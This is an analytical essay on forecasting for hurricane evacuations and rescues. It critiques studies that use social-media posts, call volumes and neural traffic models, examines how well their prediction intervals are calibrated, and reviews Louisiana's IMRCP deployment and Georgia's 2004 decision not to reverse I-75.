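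It is also hard to convert tweets into a number of evacuees. The researchers found only 3,732 users who wrote about leaving, while evacuation orders covered millions of people. A manager would need to know how many evacuees each tweet represents, and data from one hurricane can't show whether that ratio holds in the next. People had an unusually long time to post about Irma because Florida declared a state of emergency more than five days before landfall, compared with two days for Hurricane Michael in 2018.

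Posts may be more useful for learning what information people need. Some people who planned to stay mentioned their jobs, their pets or a shortage of gas. If many people wrongly believe that a shelter is closed or won't take dogs, officials can correct them while there is still time to leave.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to forecast such needs in *Forecasting People's Needs in Hurricane Events from Social Network*. One LSTM processed the weather data, and another used its output to predict what survivors would ask for. The model outperformed three other language and neural-network models on data from hurricanes Sandy, Harvey and Irma. A helpline could use such a forecast to prepare answers, but it would still need to forecast the number of calls to decide how many operators to hire.

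### Why fewer calls can mean greater need

Call volume measures how many people seek help and reach someone. After a storm, damage and power failures can increase the need for help while making it harder to call.

| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Households that need help | 200 | 600 |
| Share that can reach 911 | 90% | 10% |
| Households that get through | 180 | 60 |
| Calls from each of them | 1 | 2 |
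| Calls received | 180 | 120 |

Suppose that need in an area triples while calls for help fall by a third, from 180 to 120. A model that forecast 120 calls would be perfectly accurate, but a manager who used the forecast to measure need would conclude that need had fallen and send help elsewhere.

Power failures prevent some people from calling 911. Intrado, which runs a backup center for 911 calls, gets about 70% of its usual daily volume from internet phone services and business phone systems, which don't work without power. The share for 911 as a whole may be quite different.

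The call center can fail too. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, calls to Houston's 311 line jumped from 5,800 to 25,000 a day, according to Route Fifty's *Why Houston Untethered Its 311 Service After Hurricane Ike* (2015). The storm blew out the building's windows, and the center closed for two days. Training a model on that record would teach it to predict that demand disappears just after it peaks.

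Demand can also move from one channel to another. *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies* (Leavitt, 2025) describes how, during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, rescue requests overwhelmed the 911 centers and officials told residents to use social media instead. A count of tweets alone would have shown a surge partly caused by this advice.

When calls from a district stop, managers can judge whether this is a warning sign by comparing it with the number of calls they would expect. If people in a district normally make five calls an hour and the calls are independent, the chance of an hour with no calls is e^−5, or 0.7%, so an hour without calls is a good reason to check whether the phones work. If they normally make one call every two hours, the chance is e^−0.5, or 61%, so an hour without calls is very weak evidence of a problem. It would take 10 such hours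 in a row to be as unlikely as one in the first district.

These calculations are rough because real calls come in clusters. In Quebec, the variance of daily calls was about five times what this formula assumes. A district may also make no calls because everyone has evacuated, so managers need to compare the calls with power outages and with estimates of how many people stayed.

Repeat calls inflate the count of requests for help. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the 2022 Buffalo blizzard, which killed 47 people, in *Explainable GeoAI and statistical analysis reveal complementary insights*. They removed 326 repeat calls to 311, roughly 3% of the total, but their method caught only calls from the same address about the same problem. Ten neighbors who reported the same unplowed street would still count as ten requests. They also found that a neighborhood's use of 311 in earlier snow seasons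 was a key factor in its requests during the blizzard. Residents of some neighborhoods call more because they are used to calling, and a model trained on call volume would give those neighborhoods priority.

Web searches are even harder to interpret, because people search for whatever is in the news. A television report about a hurricane can prompt millions of searches by people hundreds of miles from danger. Specific searches, such as for an open shelter in a particular county, are probably a better sign of need, but there are fewer of them. Residents without power or a phone signal can't search.

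Social-media users also differ from the population. Li and colleagues estimate that young people, women and people with high incomes were overrepresented among the users they studied. Vulnerable places can still be represented in the data. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) found that during Harvey, a larger share of households asked for rescue on Twitter in neighborhoods with heavier rain, lower incomes, and more elderly or Black residents. However, the analysis included only neighborhoods with at least one request, so it doesn't measure how many places needed rescue but never posted.

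### Which neighborhoods to search first

Emergency managers can rank neighborhoods without relying on calls for help by using information collected before the storm. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes a model that does this for the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane, when rescuers arrive from all over the country and know little about the area. The model uses census data to identify tracts where residents would have trouble leaving, and National Flood Insurance Program data to identify places at greater risk of flooding.

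Leavitt, a Coast Guard officer and first author of the paper on the tool, had already built a similar model for a master's thesis. Leavitt trained it on requests sent during Harvey to the Cajun Navy, volunteers who rescue people with their own boats. Of 1,165 census tracts, 513 had at least one request. Leavitt used census data to predict which tracts had requests. The best method, a random forest, was right 65% of the time.

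Predicting "no request" everywhere would have been right 56% of the time. Because that would mean searching nowhere, Leavitt reasonably prefers to compare the model with searching everywhere, which would be right about 44% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because missing a family on a roof is far worse than searching an empty street. Leavitt also reports a ranking score of 0.695, which means that, given one tract with a request and one without, the model ranks the first higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

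The thesis uses the terms for its two kinds of error inconsistently, so it is unclear how many tracts with requests the model missed. Under the definition in the methods chapter, the reported figures imply that it missed about half of them. Under the definition implied in the discussion, it missed 23% of them and wrongly flagged about 44% of those without requests. A rescue coordinator would want to know which is correct before using the forecasts to leave any tract until last.

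The model may also have learned partly from each tract's population. Many of its inputs are numbers of people or households, such as the number of single parents, and a tract with more people is more likely to produce at least one request. A tract with one request also counts the same as a tract with fifty.

Leavitt tested the model only on other tracts from Harvey. The thesis also applies it to a hypothetical hurricane near Wilmington, North Carolina, but there were no real rescue requests to compare with the resulting map. The map therefore shows only that the model can be run for another place, though Leavitt takes it as evidence that the model works in other places.

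Leavitt acknowledges that the requests probably don't represent everyone who needed help, because people had to know about the Cajun Navy's reporting tool and be able to use it. A tract where nobody could get online counts as one that didn't need rescue. If the 2026 tool is still trained on these requests, it could repeat that mistake in the next hurricane, even though it doesn't depend on live messages.

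### Less access to posts, and less reason to trust them

Li and colleagues collected tweets through a service that searched Twitter's full archive of public posts. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, replaced free access to its data, including its program for academic researchers, with paid plans. An agency can pay for access, but it will have less published research to rely on if fewer researchers can afford to test the methods on recent storms.

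No other data source fully replaces tweets. Li and colleagues suggest Instagram, Reddit and Google search data as additional sources. Facebook's movement counts, which Rashid and colleagues used for Hurricane Ian, show where people have gone but not what they plan to do. A classifier trained on tweets from 2017 would also need testing on posts from another site, where people may write differently and far fewer users may live in the threatened county.

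False posts are another problem. Li and colleagues' classifier identifies posts that express a plan to leave, whether or not the plan is real. They found only 4,173 such tweets in two weeks, so a few hundred fake ones in one evening, which language models can easily produce, could look like the start of a mass evacuation. A false rescue request can do more direct harm because it may divert a boat from someone who is drowning.

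### What an early signal is worth

The best argument for using posts anyway is that they can arrive before any other evidence. Even a biased sample can show change. If the share of evacuees who post about leaving stays the same from day to day, a doubling of posts probably means that the number of evacuees has doubled, whether that share is one in 1,000 or one in 500. Roy and colleagues' traffic forecasts offer some support for using posts, since tweets became useful for forecasting 11 to 15 hours ahead, as current traffic counts became less useful.

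Researchers can also correct some of the bias. In *Predicting hurricane evacuation behavior synthesizing data from travel surveys and social media*, Bhowmik, Eluru and colleagues (2024) matched 2,300 Twitter users from Hurricane Irma with similar people in a representative national travel survey, which improved their predictions of who evacuated. Matching works for characteristics that both sources record, but it can't recover the plans of people who lost their internet connection.

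A message can be useful to a rescue crew even if the sender isn't typical of the county, as long as the crew has an address and some reason to believe the request. Requests from several sources can also help direct a search. *Water Kept Rising*, an account on the US intelligence community's website, describes how a team combined 911 calls with Coast Guard call logs during the Houston floods, separated distress calls from reports of crime, and mapped them for search and rescue crews.

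RAND's *How the U.S. Coast Guard Can Leverage Social Media* found that a growing share of maritime distress calls reaches the Coast Guard indirectly, through social media, 911 or cell phones, often without the location data needed to find the caller quickly. It also found that the Coast Guard lacks the capacity to collect and analyze the volume of social-media data that could help.

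## Whether the models' error margins can be trusted

A manager needs to know both the forecast and how far off it might be. Suppose a highway can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour and a model forecasts that 3,600 will try to use it at 5 p.m. The road can probably carry the traffic if the model is rarely off by more than 200, but there is a real chance of a long queue if it is often off by 900.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 2,700 to 4,500 vehicles with 90% probability. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. It can be checked by counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals. For well-calibrated 90% intervals, the count should be about 90 out of 100, and usually between 84 and 96 if the forecasts are independent. A count of 75 would mean the intervals are too narrow.

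Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals, can look right overall but be wrong during an evacuation. If the intervals contain 92% of outcomes in 95 ordinary hours and 52% in five evacuation hours, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Forecasts from the same storm are also far from independent, so if a hurricane changes course, intervals at hundreds of detectors can miss together.

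### A 90% interval that covers about 81%

Roy and colleagues give a 90% interval for their forecasts of traffic on I-75 and I-95. A second model predicts the size of each error by averaging the errors in the three most similar situations on record. The interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.65 times that predicted error.

As evidence that the interval works, the paper reports that the model's forecast always lies inside it. But the forecast is the interval's midpoint, so this would be true even if the interval were only plus or minus one vehicle. Judging whether the interval is reliable requires knowing how many of the observed flows fell inside it, which the paper doesn't report.

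They also say the interval is wide where the error is large and almost zero where the forecast is perfect. That would be impressive if the second model had not been trained on those errors, but they don't say which errors it was trained on.

The multiplier is wrong too. For errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 90% fall within 1.65 standard deviations of zero. But Roy and colleagues multiply the average absolute error, which is smaller than the standard deviation:

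average absolute error = √(2/π) × standard deviation = 0.80 × standard deviation

Their interval therefore extends 1.65 × 0.80, or 1.32, standard deviations each way, which covers about 81% of outcomes. To cover 90%, the multiplier should be 2.06 instead of 1.65. If the forecast is 3,000 vehicles and the predicted error is 400, their interval runs from 2,340 to 3,660, when it should run from about 2,180 to 3,820. Outcomes would fall outside the narrower interval almost twice as often as a manager expects.

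Even 81% is optimistic, because it assumes that the second model's estimate of the average error is exact. An average of three errors is often too low by chance, which reduces the coverage to about 75%.

### The Milton score doesn't measure calibration

Rafi and Hasan measure uncertainty differently for Hurricane Milton. For each hour, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the observed flows across the network. They find that 93.6% of predictions fall within 1.5 standard deviations of that mean. They take this as a sign of reliability, since about 87% of values in a normal distribution fall within that range.

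This range reflects the difference between busy and quiet detectors, and nobody can calculate it until the traffic has passed, so it isn't a prediction interval. Suppose the mean is 1,800 vehicles an hour and the standard deviation is 1,000, so the range runs from 300 to 3,300. Forecasting 1,800 at every detector would then score 100%, and a forecast of 500 would count as a success even at a detector that counted 3,200. A forecast of 3,500 would count as a failure even if it were exactly right.

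Rafi and Hasan's own results show that the score can rise as forecasts get worse. On I-4 eastbound, it rose from 85.4% for forecasts one hour ahead to 94.5% for forecasts six hours ahead, while R² fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The highest overall score, 95.0%, went to a graph network with no LSTM, although its RMSE was 27% higher than the proposed model's. Rafi and Hasan suggest that their model scores lower because it captures sharper peaks. If that is right, which is plausible, the score penalizes models for capturing those peaks, and that is a good reason not to use it.

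The Milton study gives no interval for individual forecasts. Rahman and Hasan's study of Irma and Rashid and colleagues' study of Ian summarize accuracy with a network-wide RMSE. A manager could use Milton's six-hour RMSE of 547 to calculate a rough 90% interval of plus or minus 900 vehicles, assuming errors are normally distributed. But the RMSE on I-75 northbound was 676, so the same interval would cover only about 82% of outcomes there. The manager also wouldn't know Milton's RMSE until the evacuation was over.

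### Ensembles and quantile forecasts

One way to get an interval is to train several networks and measure how much their forecasts differ. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes deep ensembles, in which each network learns from all the training data but starts from different random weights. A manager can be more confident if three networks forecast 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100 vehicles than if they forecast 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200.

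The disagreement can also show where a forecast is weak. In *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (2025), it was concentrated in bands 20 to 60 meters wide along the edge of the predicted fire.

But disagreement between networks reflects only what they have failed to learn, not the random variation in traffic. Networks trained on the same 11 hurricanes may also all make the same mistake. In *CONTINA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of interval on forecasts of taxi and bike-share demand one hour ahead. For New York's bikes, intervals based on networks trained on different random samples of the data covered only 31% of outcomes, against a target of 90%.

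Quantile forecasts deal with random variation directly by giving a low value that the outcome should fall below 5% of the time and a high value that it should exceed 5% of the time. For the high value, the training penalty is 95 points when the forecast is 100 vehicles too low but 5 points when it is 100 too high, so the network learns to set that value high. The interval can be wider on one side, which suits an evacuation, where traffic can surge well above the forecast but can't fall below zero. The network learns these limits from past events, though, so a larger evacuation may exceed them.

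### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors. It works with any model and doesn't assume that errors are normal:

1. Train the model on one set of data.
2. Make forecasts for a separate calibration set, and list the sizes of the errors in order.
3. For a 90% interval, multiply the number of errors plus one by 0.9 and round up.
4. Take the error at that position in the list, and add it to and subtract it from the new forecast.

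Suppose the ten past errors are 120, 150, 180, 210, 260, 300, 340, 420, 510 and 700 vehicles. Step 3 gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the interval uses the tenth error, 700. If the new forecast is 3,000, the interval is 2,300 to 3,700.

This works because the new error brings the total to 11. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest, so it will be no larger than 700 about 91% of the time. Using the ninth error instead would give 9/11, or 82%. For a 95% interval, step 3 would require the eleventh error, but there are only ten. A 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and a 90% interval at least nine.

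Even then, the guaranteed coverage is only an average over many possible calibration sets. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the distribution of the actual coverage for a particular set. With ten errors in the set, this distribution implies that coverage will be below 80% for about one set in nine. When the paper applied the standard method to flood risk, the intervals for extreme events were either too wide to be informative or too narrow. Its proposed remedy is to estimate errors beyond the largest on record using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values.

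A hurricane study that counted each detector and hour separately would have thousands of forecast errors, but they would come from only a few storms. A more cautious researcher could hold out each of Florida's 12 hurricanes in turn and record the model's worst error on I-75 for each storm. The resulting 12 errors would be enough for a 90% interval but not for a 95% one.

### When the next storm is different

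The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning the new error is equally likely to fall at any place in the list. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that error margins contain the true value less often than intended when new cases come from a harder group than the calibration cases. Hurricanes easily break the assumption because evacuations vary so much from storm to storm.

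The best evidence of what this does in a disaster comes from power outages. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, forecast how severe outages would be in US counties. They trained their model on data from 2022, calibrated its 90% intervals on data from 2023 and tested them on data from 2024.

| Type of event in 2024 | Coverage | Coverage when calibrated by type |
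|---|---|---|
| All events | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| Thunderstorms and similar | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| Floods | 58.4% | 83.8% |
| Tropical cyclones | 47.6% | 79.2% |

An interval that looked nearly right overall was wrong more often than not in hurricanes. The calibration year had 448 county records of tropical-cyclone outages, each covering six hours, while 2024 had 1,783, including those from Beryl, Helene and Milton. (Golkar and colleagues write that no major hurricane struck the US mainland in 2023, which overlooks Idalia.)

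Calibrating each type of event separately helped a good deal and made the intervals only 11% wider on average. Golkar and colleagues present this as a way to diagnose the problem rather than a method ready for use, because their event types came from reports compiled afterward. This matters less for hurricane evacuations, since people know that a hurricane is coming. But coverage for tropical cyclones still reached only 79%. The team attributes this to the small number of calibration records, though there were 448 and a 90% interval requires only nine. More likely, those records came from a few storms that were unlike the ones in 2024.

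They also tried adding the training year's data to the calibration set. Overall coverage fell to 79.1%, because a model's errors are smaller on data it has already seen. If Roy and colleagues' second model learned from training errors, their interval has the same problem.

Another correction gives more weight to past errors from conditions like the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that this works if the conditions change but the relationship between conditions and outcomes doesn't. In an evacuation, that relationship may change too, for example if people respond differently to similar orders. The correction also requires data from past storms that resemble the new one.

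### Intervals that adjust during the event

Adaptive methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate that the method aims for:

new rate = old rate + 0.005 × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. Starting from 10%, a miss lowers the rate to 9.55%, so the next interval uses a slightly larger past error. A success raises the rate to 10.05%.

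Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches 10% over time however the data change, but it may do so very slowly. With these settings, the share after T forecasts is guaranteed to be within 181/T of 10%. For hourly forecasts, that guarantees nothing for the first eight days, and it takes about five months, much longer than an evacuation lasts, to guarantee a share within five percentage points of 10%.

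A plausible evacuation isn't much better than this worst case. Suppose every past error came from ordinary traffic and was below 700, while the evacuation produces errors of 1,500. No past error is large enough, so the intervals keep missing. After 23 misses in a row, the target rate falls below zero and the method gives an infinitely wide interval. It then alternates between infinite intervals and misses, which eventually produces 90% coverage but gives a manager no useful information. With six-hour forecasts, the first error also isn't known until six hours later. A larger step of 0.05 would cut the 23 misses to three, but the width would then fluctuate in normal conditions.

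Yang and colleagues improve on this by adding each new error to the list, dropping the oldest, and adjusting the step size separately for each area. They trained their models on data from January to November, calibrated them on December, and tested them on the next four months. The table shows coverage for bike-share demand in the Chicago area where coverage was worst, against a target of 90%.

| Method | January | April |
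|---|---|---|
| Quantile forecasts | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of quantile forecasts | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Standard conformal | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Adaptive conformal | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| CONTINA | 89.0% | 89.1% |

The standard conformal intervals were based on errors from December and became much too narrow by April, probably because more people cycle in spring. The adaptive methods adjusted to this change, but it was gradual and they had four months of hourly data, whereas an evacuation may double the traffic overnight. They also need working detectors to check whether the last interval contained the actual value, and many detectors fail as a hurricane arrives.

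Other traffic tests also have plenty of data. *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses four standard road-traffic datasets and sets aside 40% of each for calibration. Setting aside the same share of Irma's 120 evacuation hours would give 48 hours of calibration data, all from one storm.

### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

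If a model can't give reliable intervals in new situations, it would help to know when a situation is new. One approach is to ignore forecasts with high estimated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) proposes choosing an uncertainty cutoff so that the remaining forecasts reach a required accuracy.

Error margins are useful only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) warns that its city traffic model may be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions because the model's weights are fixed after training. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) notes that the forecasts of vehicles' paths used in self-driving cars can lose accuracy sharply while still looking plausible, with no rise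 in the reported uncertainty.

One safeguard is to monitor the model's errors and raise an alarm when their pattern changes. However, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that such methods have to wait for errors to occur. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), detection took 8.2 time steps when the method was given a description of the new conditions in advance and 12.4 when it wasn't. That delay may be acceptable in a car, where a step is usually a fraction of a second, but in an hourly traffic forecast, twelve steps would be half a day.

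*Forecasting the Past* (2026) avoids waiting to see whether a forecast was right by having the model forecast movements that have already happened. It measures how strongly the resulting error would change the network's final layer if training continued. A large value suggests unfamiliar conditions, and the method detected new cities, new weather and collisions. An agency could try this method on the last few hours of traffic, although a model trained on ordinary weeks would probably raise an alarm in every evacuation. An alarm that detects whether the current hurricane differs from earlier ones would be more useful to managers.

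Some of that requires no neural network, because a program can check whether each input is within the range of the training data. Rahman and Hasan estimated that the population under mandatory orders peaked at about 3.4 million for Irma, while Rafi and Hasan count about 5.0 million people under orders for Milton. If the two counts are comparable and no training storm had a higher count than Irma, this check would have warned managers that Milton was outside that range. The warning could have come as soon as officials issued the orders, before the traffic revealed any forecast error.

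## Forecasts in operation and how emergency managers use them

Louisiana has installed a deep-learning system that gives traffic managers forecasts of hurricane traffic. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) began developing the system, Integrated Modeling for Road Condition Prediction (IMRCP), in 2015. No major storm arrived during the test season covered by FHWA's 2023 report, so the evidence comes from past hurricanes and from staff who tried the software in calm weather. Hurricane Frances in 2004 provides better evidence of a forecast influencing a decision, but that forecast was only a comparison with the day before.

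### Seven days of congestion on 8,000 stretches of road

*Deploying scalable traffic prediction models for efficient management in real-world large transportation* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two models built for IMRCP. Both cover about 8,000 links, or short stretches of road, on Louisiana's evacuation routes. One forecasts congestion in six-hour periods from three days before landfall to three days after. The other, an LSTM, uses the last 24 hours of speeds to forecast the speed one to six hours ahead.

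The models were trained on data from hurricanes Barry (2019), Laura, Delta and Zeta (2020), and Ida (2021). The traffic data include speeds but not vehicle counts, so the models can't forecast evacuation demand or traffic flow. A manager can use the forecasts to see where a queue is likely to form, but not to estimate how many people will be in it.

The seven-day model is a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that passes its inputs through several layers of calculations and has no memory of earlier time steps. Its inputs are the link's characteristics (location, direction, lanes and usual speed), the time of day, the time and distance to landfall, the hurricane's category, and whether the storm will hit the eastern or western half of the coast. The model predicts whether congestion on the link will be "heavy" (average speed below 50% of the previous week's average), "light" (50%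 to 75%) or "none" (above 75%).

Averaging speeds over six hours can mask short periods of severe congestion. Suppose traffic on a link normally moves at 65 miles an hour. If it slows to 10 for one hour and moves normally for the other five, the average is about 56, or 86% of normal, and the congestion label is "none". Two hours at 10 miles an hour would count only as light congestion.

The seven-day forecast doesn't use evacuation orders as an input, so it is the same whether officials order people to leave today or tomorrow, and it can't help them choose between the two. FHWA's *Integrated Modeling for Road Condition Prediction Phase 4* (2023) recommends that future models account for evacuation decisions.

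### What 82% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues report that the seven-day model is 82% accurate. That would be unimpressive on the original data, where 83% of the examples had no congestion, because forecasting "no congestion" everywhere would have been slightly more accurate.

The researchers resampled the congested examples so the model would train on equal numbers of each label. They don't say outright whether they also balanced the test data, but they must have, given their other scores. With light and heavy congestion combined, the model correctly identified 85% of the congested cases and 84% of the clear ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 cases with the original mix.

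| | Actually congested | Actually clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast congested | 145 | 133 | 278 |
| Forecast clear | 25 | 697 | 722 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 278 congestion warnings (52%) are right. Jiang and colleagues report 81%, which is possible only if about half of the test cases were congested. On such data, always predicting "no congestion" would be right about half the time, so the model has skill.

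A manager's experience of the model would still differ from what the 82% figure suggests. With the original mix of cases, the model would be right in 842 of 1,000, barely better than always answering "no congestion". It is more useful than that constant answer because it finds most of the congestion, but it also gives many false alarms. Based on the table, it would issue about 2,200 congestion warnings across 8,000 links in an average six-hour period, and almost 1,100 of them would be wrong. The share of correct warnings should be higher the day before landfall, when more of the roads are congested.

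Jiang and colleagues accept false alarms because they consider it worse to miss congestion that could trap evacuees. That is reasonable if a warning leads someone to check a camera, but less so if it sends one of the few available crews to the wrong highway.

A version trained without balancing was 85% accurate, but it found only 52% of the congestion, and only a third of its congestion warnings were right. These scores fit a test set in which about 10% of cases were congested, not 17%. If 10% is closer to what managers would face, only about 37% of the balanced model's warnings would be right.

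Some of the published scores can't be correct. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy for each label, so it can't be 82% when the model identifies 84% of the clear cases and 85% of the congested ones. The discrepancy is small, but it is another reason not to rely much on a difference of a few points.

### Hurricanes the model already knew

Jiang and colleagues split their examples into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated this five times. They kept the mix of labels the same in each part but don't describe keeping any hurricane out of training. Five storms, 8,000 links and 28 periods make about 1.1 million examples, but these cover only five evacuations.

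The inputs also make it easy for the model to tell the storms apart. Zeta is the only Category 3 storm in the data, Barry is the only Category 1, and Ida is the only Category 4 that hit the eastern half of the coast. The model can learn where traffic slowed during Ida and apply that to the Ida examples in the test. Removing the time and distance to landfall lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%. This may be because the storm's position helps predict congestion or because it helps the model recall a particular storm, and only a test on a new hurricane could show which explanation is right.

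Jiang and colleagues criticize Rahman and Hasan for training and testing their model on Hurricane Irma alone, which leaves its performance in other hurricanes unknown. The same objection applies to Jiang and colleagues' own test. They plan to handle a new type of hurricane by adding its data to the training set, which would help with later storms but not with the new hurricane itself.

The IMRCP team had run a better test on an earlier model, which used older machine-learning methods to predict which road links a storm would affect and how fast traffic would move on them. The team left Hurricane Delta out of the training data and then forecast the traffic during that storm. FHWA reports "substantial agreement" with the observed speeds but shows this only with maps and graphs, so the result can't be compared with the 82%.

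A simple baseline would also have been informative, because congestion in these hurricanes was concentrated in one day. Jiang and colleagues found that links within 50 miles of the storm's path that became congested at some point in the week averaged 6.2 hours of congestion on the day before landfall, 0.5 hours two days before and 0.1 hours three days before. A manager could predict some of this congestion by expecting it only on the main routes out of the threatened area on the day before landfall. The researchers compared their network with two other machine-learning methods, which scored 75% and 79%, but not with a rule like this.

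The model was less accurate for people's return trips, at 69% over the three days after landfall. The researchers point out that these trips are less predictable because no order tells people when to go home.

### Speeds up to six hours ahead

Jiang and colleagues scored the speed forecasts only on links that had heavy congestion during the week, a good choice because thousands of quiet links would otherwise hide the errors on congested ones. The table gives the average percentage error. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values, and the simple recurrent network is a forerunner of the LSTM.

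| Hours ahead | ARIMA | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 20.8% | 13.8% |

The LSTM's advantage is largest for forecasts six hours ahead, where it would be most useful. On two links that the researchers plot for Hurricane Ida, one on I-59 and one on I-10, the simple recurrent network's six-hour forecasts predicted the start of congestion four to five hours late, which would have left a manager only an hour or two of warning. The LSTM got the start about right, and its forecast of the lowest speed was off by around 10 miles an hour, compared with 30 for the simple network and 45 for ARIMA.

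These examples come from a storm in the training data, though. In five of the error table's nine rows, the mean absolute error is also larger than the RMSE, which is impossible. For the LSTM's three-hour forecasts, the table lists a mean absolute error of 8.76 miles an hour and an RMSE of 6.72. The six-hour RMSE is also 8.76, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong cell. The percentage errors may be sound, but readers can't check them against the other columns.

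The system can also give a 95% interval for each speed forecast. It runs the network 50 times, switching off different parts at random each time, and takes the average of the results plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This spread leaves out the random variation in traffic, so the interval is likely to be too narrow. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many observed speeds fell inside the intervals.

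### A test season without a hurricane

Jiang and colleagues write that their framework "has been proven to provide support" for managing evacuations. FHWA's report contains no example of such support. The evaluation covered May to August 2022, when no major storm came, so Louisiana's transportation department had no chance to use IMRCP during one.

That was unlucky but not unusual. Jiang and colleagues count four major hurricanes that struck Louisiana between 2010 and 2023, all in 2020 and 2021. A one-season trial there would have included no major hurricane in 12 of those 14 years.

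The evaluators instead checked IMRCP's speeds against records from Hurricane Ida for August 28 to 30, 2021, at locations in New Orleans and Baton Rouge. According to the report, the training data came from storms in 2020, so Ida was probably new to the model. The evaluators found the speeds reliable most of the time after Ida came ashore on August 29, but wrong more often the day before, when the evacuation was at its peak. Accuracy after landfall is much less useful to a manager, because few people are trying to escape by then.

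Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, from 15 minutes to two hours. They were relatively poor at two of the four locations, one on I-10 in eastern New Orleans and one on I-12 near the Amite River. Even a perfect two-hour forecast would have come too late for lane reversals, which FHWA says take about 24 hours to set up in Louisiana, though it might have helped with speed limits or message signs.

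This was not an outside evaluation, because Jiaqi Ma co-wrote both the paper by Jiang and colleagues and FHWA's five-author report.

The evaluators also led transportation department staff through a set of tasks in the software. Everyone agreed it was easy to use, and about two-thirds agreed it was useful for making decisions. The rest were unsure, partly because some of them don't make such decisions. None of the participants had used IMRCP in their work before, so these are first impressions of the interface. They don't show whether staff would trust a forecast that contradicted their own judgment, or notice when a forecast was wrong.

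Staff thought IMRCP could help them answer requests for public information, review what happened after a crash or a storm, and monitor flooding and winter weather. Traffic operators said they usually learn which roads are in trouble from phone calls, experience, emergency operations staff and people out scouting. Having weather, water levels and traffic on one map would save them time, even without a forecast.

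Ohio tested IMRCP in real winter storms. During heavy snow on January 16 and 17, 2022, the state cut the speed limit on part of I-90 near Cleveland from 70 miles an hour to 50, then 40, then 30. IMRCP's two-hour forecast correctly showed very slow traffic that morning. But FHWA doesn't say that the forecast led to the lower limits, and Ohio already had weather stations and signs dedicated to that job. After plowing, one snow and ice coordinator compared IMRCP's predicted road conditions with the actual ones. Such comparisons are a sensible way to decide how far to trust a tool, but hurricane staff would get few chances to make them.

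Such a system also takes work to keep running between storms. FHWA's *Integrated Modeling for Road Condition Prediction Phase 3 Project Report*, which covers an earlier trial in Kansas City, lists getting and maintaining the data feeds as a significant challenge. A state that adopts IMRCP also has to build a model of its own road network and train the traffic model on its own records.

### The decision not to reverse I-75

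Rafi and Hasan cite Hurricane Frances as a case in which predicted demand influenced a decision. On September 2, 2004, traffic was heavy on northbound I-75, and Georgia officials reported long delays. FHWA's evaluators, who were in Florida's emergency operations center, write that Georgia officials feared even higher demand on September 3 would trap evacuees on the highway. The officials were considering reversing the southbound lanes.

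Georgia decided against reversing the lanes after Florida's staff, who had no trained model, compared hourly traffic counts on a website with the previous day's. Paul Clark of Florida's transportation department gives the same account in FHWA's *Transportation Evacuation Planning and Operations Workshop* (2005) and says the drop in demand made the reversal unnecessary.

Traffic counts from farther south give advance notice, because a car that passes a counter 200 miles south of the Georgia line takes more than three hours to reach the line at 60 miles an hour. But the notice lasts only as long as the drive, and Georgia needed to know about traffic for the whole next day, so Florida's staff had to assume that the downward trend would continue.

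Staff were also treating traffic flow as demand, although the counters had missed the congestion around Ocala, and a queue there could have lowered the counts farther north. But they had reports from the highway patrol and local traffic centers, so they weren't relying on the counts alone.

It is hard to say whether the decision was right. FHWA's evaluators say that the traffic later observed on State Road 528 seems to support Florida's decision not to reverse lanes there, but they do not make a similar assessment for I-75. Florida also put up signs where I-75 meets I-10 encouraging drivers to take I-10, which may partly explain any later drop in traffic at the Georgia line. The case shows that managers will act on a demand forecast when they need one, and that a simple comparison was enough to persuade them.

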